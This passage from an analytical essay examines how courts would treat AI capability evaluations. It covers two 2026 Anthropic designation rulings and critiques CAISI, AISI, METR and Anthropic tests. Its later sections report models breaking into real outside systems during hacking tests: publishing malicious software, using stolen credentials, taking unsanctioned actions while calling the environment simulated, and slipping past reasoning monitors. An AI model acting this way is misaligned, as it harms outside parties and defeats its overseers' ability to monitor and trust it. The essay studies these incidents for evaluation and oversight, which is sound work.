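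*Daubert* would apply if the Federal Trade Commission sued a developer in federal court, or if the Justice Department asked a jury for a penalty. It does not apply in an agency's own proceedings, where the Administrative Procedure Act lets the agency receive almost any relevant material. A court that later reviews the agency's decision does not use *Daubert* to remove evidence from the record, although it can still find that evidence too weak. Judges often relax the rules of evidence when they decide on a temporary order, and state courts have their own tests. EU courts have no equivalent to *Daubert*, and they generally admit evidence freely and then decide how credible it is.

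A court might therefore keep a jury from hearing evidence based on an evaluation method that is good enough to support an agency's order. An evaluator who improvised prompts, kept no list of abandoned settings and can't estimate how often the grader was wrong would have trouble satisfying most of the *Daubert* factors. An evaluator who followed a written procedure that a second laboratory had repeated would have a much better chance of getting the evidence admitted.

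### Two courts on the Anthropic designations

Two 2026 rulings show how much American judges can differ over technical claims about an AI model. In March the US Department of War (the Pentagon) excluded Anthropic from its supply chain under two separate laws, during the dispute mentioned earlier over military use of its Claude models. Neither case involved a test score, but both courts had to decide how much an agency needs to know about a model before acting.

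In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's technical case was a four-page memo claiming that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The record contained no evidence of how it could do that. Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it can't access a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before use. The government then stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future update.

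Lin held that the department should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before the designation, because the company could easily have corrected the mistake. The government had shown no particular need for urgency, and it could not claim secrecy because it had filed the entire record in public.

Lin found the department's reasons inadequate too. An official wrote the memo one business day after Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence branch, but the assessment came from the official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The department asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but it didn't discuss any alternatives. The government asked for the "most deferential" review, as in *Baltimore Gas*, and Lin answered that even maximum deference could not help without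 some articulable basis for suspecting sabotage.

Lin also read a declaration from Anthropic that was not in the department's record, but used it only to understand the technology, not to decide whether the designation was wise. An American court may limit its use of a provider's own retest in the same way, whereas the General Court could weigh it as evidence. Lin cancelled the designation, made an earlier injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

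Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law lets an agency delay notice when national security is urgently at stake, but the agency must give notice and an opportunity to respond as soon as practicable. Challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit and must be filed within 60 days. The majority found that the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then given the company a fair chance to contest it.

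The majority found "ample support" for the department's concern. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it, even though the government had abandoned its claim about tampering after installation.

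This is thin evidence by the standards of an AI evaluation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, which appears to be the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also described. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national security work, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. An evaluator who tested the wrong version would expect the provider to object. But the majority asked only whether the department's worry was reasonable, and a few refusals by a related model were apparently enough to show that it was.

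The majority also accepted the department's reasons for rejecting milder measures. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the Secretary preferred a "clean break" to a slow and uncertain review of each system that used Claude.

The difference between the two statutes explains much of the disagreement. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The statute in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" how a product works. The majority there read this to include openly building in restrictions, so it did not need to find that Anthropic had bad intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant hostile or deceptive conduct. According to Steptoe, the majority also thought that courts should resolve ambiguity in the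 government's favour because of national security. If so, *Loper Bright* may give companies less protection in this field than elsewhere.

The courts also disagreed about urgency, and differences between the statutes explain less of that disagreement. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August ruling about Hesai, a company on a public list of "Chinese military companies". As Lin described that ruling, the government must normally disclose its unclassified evidence and hear the company first, unless it shows a specific need to hurry. The panel in Anthropic's case accepted that the department had to move quickly. In April, when refusing to suspend the exclusion, the panel had stressed that the country was in "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An agency acting outside wartime should not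 count on a court accepting its claim of urgency as readily.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

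### Twelve successes before the judges

Suppose an evaluator tests the version of a model that customers buy, giving it one attempt on each of 40 mock company networks, and the model succeeds 12 times. The authority announced a 20 per cent threshold in advance, kept full records, disclosed the transcripts and answered the provider's objections. For the American order, suppose also that Congress has let an agency require a filter on any model that exceeds the threshold.

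| Decision | Likely outcome | Deciding ground |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine | Annulled | No proof of an intentional or negligent breach |
| EU withdrawal | Annulled | Evidence cannot support so severe a measure |
| EU order to add a filter | Upheld only with further evidence of systemic risk | Completeness of the evidence, under *Tetra Laval* |
| US agency order to add a filter | Upheld | Substantial evidence that the model exceeds the threshold |
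| US penalty for a false claim about a filter | Government wins | Result is almost impossible if the claim is true |

The judges could not uphold the EU fine through their unlimited jurisdiction, which lets them change the amount but not make up for a missing infringement. The provider also has a second argument, because the confidence interval extends below 20 per cent and the provider gets the benefit of any doubt.

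To defend a withdrawal, the Commission would have to explain why a filter was not enough. The 40 transcripts contain no evidence on this, because the evaluator never tested the model with a better filter. An order to add a filter is easier to defend because it doesn't require that evidence. The Commission would still have to connect the test to a systemic risk, using the scores of older models and evidence of how attacks could spread across the EU. If the Commission had done that work carefully, the General Court would probably leave the final judgement to it.

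The American agency has an easier task because its hypothetical statute concerns only the success rate. If every success rate seemed equally plausible before the test, 12 successes in 40 attempts would make it about 95 per cent likely that the true rate is above 20 per cent. A reasonable person could accept that as adequate. The agency's case would be weaker if the evaluator had made all 40 attempts on a single network, because the provider could then cite *Gulf South* and argue that one experiment proves little about networks in general.

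The agency could also lose by ignoring an objection. Suppose the provider raises the earlier objection that leftover logs explain three of the successes. With nine successes, the probability that the true rate is above 20 per cent falls to about 70 per cent. A court could still uphold the order if the agency had explained this in it. If the agency had said nothing about the logs, the court would probably set the order aside under *State Farm* for failing to consider an important aspect of the problem, even though the corrected figures favoured the agency.

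The same result is much stronger evidence against a provider that made a precise promise. Suppose it had advertised that its filter stops at least 99 per cent of attempts to use the model for hacking. If that were true and the attempts were independent, the chance of 12 or more successes in 40 would be less than one in a trillion. A jury would need little help from the expert to understand this. The provider's best defence would be that the evaluator had used much more sophisticated attacks than the advertisement covered, and the jury would then have to decide what customers understood by "hacking".

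## How published frontier evaluations measure up

The authority in the last example announced its threshold, kept full records and answered the provider's objections. Evaluators of real frontier models usually do only some of this, because most publish results to inform people rather than to support an order. Four evaluations from 2026 show how much would have to change before an authority could rely on such work. Two came from government institutes, one from a nonprofit, and one from a developer examining its own models.

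### Designs and main results

In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results by item response theory, a method from exam statistics that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the model's chance of solving the task is

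1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model therefore has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together and put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 28 points. GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task were therefore about 12 times DeepSeek's. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked only about two months behind.

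The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. It failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the site's ordinary computer systems.

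METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It gives each model many tasks, fits a curve to the success rates and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, and the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

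In the developer's report, Anthropic (2026) investigates four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic also simulated the most serious incident. In the simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

### What a hostile lawyer would attack

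Anthropic's lawyer could start with AISI's ten attempts. Three successes in ten give an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the success rate, and a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would succeed at least three times in ten attempts about a third of the time. All ten attempts also used the same network, so they are poor evidence of how the model would perform on other networks.

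AISI concluded only that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, and three genuine successes are enough to support that claim. AISI also said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alerts.

The lawyer would have a better point about the model's identity. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. An order against "Mythos Preview" could therefore rest on tests of a version that Anthropic had since replaced. The newer version may or may not be better at The Last Ones, since two equally able models would differ by three or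 more successes about a quarter of the time. But it can complete Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

DeepSeek's lawyer would challenge CAISI's hacking score of 32 per cent because CAISI didn't say how many of the benchmark's 285 tasks it ran. It ran only some of them and estimated the score statistically. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way if it had run all 285 tasks, and about 12 if it had run 60.

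CAISI gives no uncertainty interval for the eight-month lag. The figure depends on trend lines through the leading models' scores and on CAISI's decision to weight the five subjects equally. DeepSeek beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but scored 46 per cent on abstract reasoning, compared with 63 per cent for Opus. A single ability score doesn't show that difference, and giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the estimated lag.

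CAISI has good answers to the charge that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, kept two of them private, and used the settings DeepSeek recommended. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a set of science questions to rule out mistakes in its set-up. That check is less useful for hacking tests, where the agent software and the token budget matter more. CAISI allowed one million tokens, by its own weighted count, whereas AISI allowed up to 50 million on its harder capture-the-flag tasks. An equal budget is fair for comparing models, but a low score on a small budget does not show that DeepSeek is harmless.

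METR's results have some of the widest intervals. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If a law restricted models with horizons above eight hours, the best estimate would put Opus 4.6 over the limit, but the authority would not have strong proof. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures to show where its ability ends. METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had measured how long people took on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

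Critics also question what the horizon measures. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. METR accepts part of this criticism. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee with little background knowledge could do in two hours, while a colleague familiar with the project might be faster. Naam's evidence would most weaken an order based on a forecast. An authority that only had to prove what a model can do now would not need the trend line, though it would still have to show that METR's tasks resemble the dangerous activity.

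A lawyer would also ask who paid for the work and who wanted the result. An earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek, published in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. When it was published, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and described its subject as "adversary AI", according to NIST. His remarks would help DeepSeek argue that the department was not impartial, but they would not show that any score was wrong. DeepSeek is better placed than most developers to prove an error, because anyone can download its model and repeat the public tests.

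METR has fewer obvious conflicts. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that private philanthropies provide most of METR's money and that METR accepts free computing credits from the major AI companies but no payments.

### When a test reaches real systems

The same outside partner supplied the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database.

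This is stronger evidence of ability than a success on a mock network, because the systems were real. But when calculating the test's ordinary success rate, the evaluator should exclude any attempt that reached the target file with outside help.

Deciding what the incidents prove about the models' tendencies is much harder. On 30 July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, after restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original run and adding signs that the environment was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified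 continuing, and admitted relying too heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs.

Another case shows why an official should not rely on a single reassuring transcript. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the run, it continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

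The wording of a test can matter as much as its network connection. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. None of the instructions in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A provider could therefore argue, with support from Anthropic's experiment, that a clearer instruction might have prevented the attack.

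AISI's July tests, in which agents took the 19 unsanctioned actions mentioned earlier, had a different fault. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, but in a number of runs its task wording also misled the agent into believing that no solution existed within the rules. Some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions, so the wording does not explain all of the rule-breaking. An authority that wanted to prove how often a model misbehaves would have to report the runs with misleading wording separately from those with correct instructions.

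Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the runs were independent, the confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 10 to 36 per cent, and a gap this large between two models with the same underlying rate would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. The nine runs may therefore represent far fewer than nine independent cases of rule-breaking.

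A fault in a test environment also casts doubt on earlier results from the same set-up. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that had internet access. It found the fourth incident only while assembling files for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. AISI scanned about 40,000 of its old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An authority that discovered such a fault during a case would have to do a similar search before relying on its other results.

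AI graders may miss the behavior they are meant to detect. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and the monitors failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, so they did not identify any real harm. For this kind of question, an authority should have a person read the transcript or use a grader that is given only the model's actions.

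### The checklist

Where the table has "unknown", a court would need to ask the evaluator.

| Check | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI on Mythos Preview | METR on time horizons | Anthropic on the four incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim stated in advance | Partly: benchmarks chosen beforehand | Unknown | Partly: same measure, new tasks | No: investigation followed the events |
| Threshold justified | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
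| Snapshot preserved | Weights are public; no hash given | Unknown | Unknown | Probably: Anthropic reran three of the models |
| Runs repeated, with intervals | Intervals for overall scores; number of runs unknown | Ten attempts on The Last Ones; no confidence interval stated | Intervals given, some very wide | Runs repeated; intervals unknown |
| Graders checked | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly automatic scoring; checks unknown | Partly: tested its monitors |
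| Method disclosed | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly; published the main transcript |
| Developer's reply recorded | No; comparison with DeepSeek's published scores | No | Unknown | Developer wrote the report |
| Evaluator independent | Of DeepSeek, but not of the US government | Of Anthropic, but relies on voluntary access | Mostly; accepts free computing credits | No; METR agreed to investigate separately |

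A judge should assess each gap by how it affects the claim at issue, not simply count the gaps. An order under a law that sets a maximum success rate would fail without a threshold, but the lack of one hardly matters if the claim is that a model can complete an attack at all. Not knowing which snapshot of the model was tested could undermine the evidence in either case.

AISI's incident report led to a much better exchange with a developer than its Mythos Preview evaluation did. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the short statement Anthropic first issued in August. On 23 October, Anthropic published its own analysis of the transcripts alongside an independent report from AISI. Readers could compare the two accounts, but nobody was required to rule on the differences.

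### Would formal rules improve testing?

People who fear that legal formality would slow testing can point to how quickly the tests become outdated. AISI warned in its Mythos Preview report that networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. About a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulations. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster trend too. A regulation that named The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulations, as the official hacking test in April would probably have needed changing before officials finished their first case.

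An established method can also become unsafe. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admitted that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced. If a law had required that practice, AISI might have needed months to change it.

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that American public law already requires rigorous, continuing evaluation. Under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, federal agencies must set goals, measure results with reliable data, compare them with a baseline and explain failures. White House guidance requires agencies to test high-impact AI systems under realistic conditions before using them, and to monitor them afterwards. Under White House procurement rules, agencies are to protect their right to test what they buy. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a contract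 forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. Such a clause would conflict with those rules if an agency accepted it for a high-stakes system.

Benchmarks, red teaming, impact assessments and audits can't by themselves show what effect a system has, because measuring an effect requires a control group. Ho and colleagues would add pilot projects, randomised trials and continuing quality checks.

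These laws govern agencies that run programmes and buy or use AI. They do not let an agency order a developer to withdraw a model or set a standard of proof for such an order. But they partly address the fear of locking in bad methods, since the 1993 Act requires agencies to measure results without prescribing one permanent test.

The history that Ho and colleagues recount also supports the critics. Some agencies treated the 1993 Act as paperwork and set goals they knew they could meet. The Social Security Administration's plan sets a target of 215 days for initial disability claims and promotes automation to reduce delays, but includes almost nothing on how the agency will measure the automated tools' accuracy. A developer could likewise respond to formal testing rules by choosing an easy benchmark and documenting it thoroughly.

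The best compromise is to make the records compulsory and leave the tasks flexible. A duty to preserve the snapshot and keep every transcript is equally useful whenever the test was designed. The AI Security Institute has already said it wants to define in advance which results would exceed a threshold. Researchers could keep exploring freely, and an authority that wanted to act on their findings would write down a claim and then run a confirmatory test. This would take some time, but only for the few results that lead to an order.

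### What records, money and science can fix

Better records would fill many of the gaps in the table with little effort. CAISI could publish the number of hacking tasks it ran, and AISI could identify the exact version of the model and report an interval for "3 out of 10". CAISI has already shown the value of such disclosure. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, it warned readers not to compare the censorship scores directly with those in its earlier DeepSeek report, because it had added questions to the test. Evaluators can also draw on existing reporting standards. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes two that its staff helped write. STREAM covers what companies should report about their tests, so far mainly for chemical and biological weapons, and AEF-1 covers outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency.

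Closing some of the other gaps would take money. METR would have to pay skilled professionals for at least 624 hours to time three people on each of the 26 long tasks for which it had only estimates. Testing a model ten times on each of 40 networks, with AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, would use up to 40 billion tokens. That would cost about $140,000 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's highest list price, and leading American models may cost considerably more. Building 40 realistic networks with active defenders would probably be harder than running the tests. AI can't yet do all of this work. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November study useful, according to Newsroom America.

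Access to evidence is a separate problem from money. METR worked with Anthropic from August to October to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. An authority with the legal power to demand the same material could close this gap by showing it to a judge in confidence.

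Researchers can't yet tell an authority how close a test has come to a model's limit. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's budget of 100 million tokens, and a larger budget would only have moved the cutoff. Researchers also lack a reliable way to establish what a model believed when it acted. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 and found only weak evidence that the model's statements about the simulation might not match its internal state.

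People can also disagree about how serious a result is without anyone being mistaken. In a NIST pilot study that Ho and colleagues describe, people trying out one AI application rated its risk at 5.00 out of 10, while expert annotators rated it at 3.58. For another application, the annotators gave the higher rating. Adding more graders would make the averages more precise, but it would not settle whose judgement the law should follow.

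Newer Claude models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replica, and only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. Anthropic suspects that changes in training account for much of the improvement. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains it. Running the same replica more often would not settle which is right.
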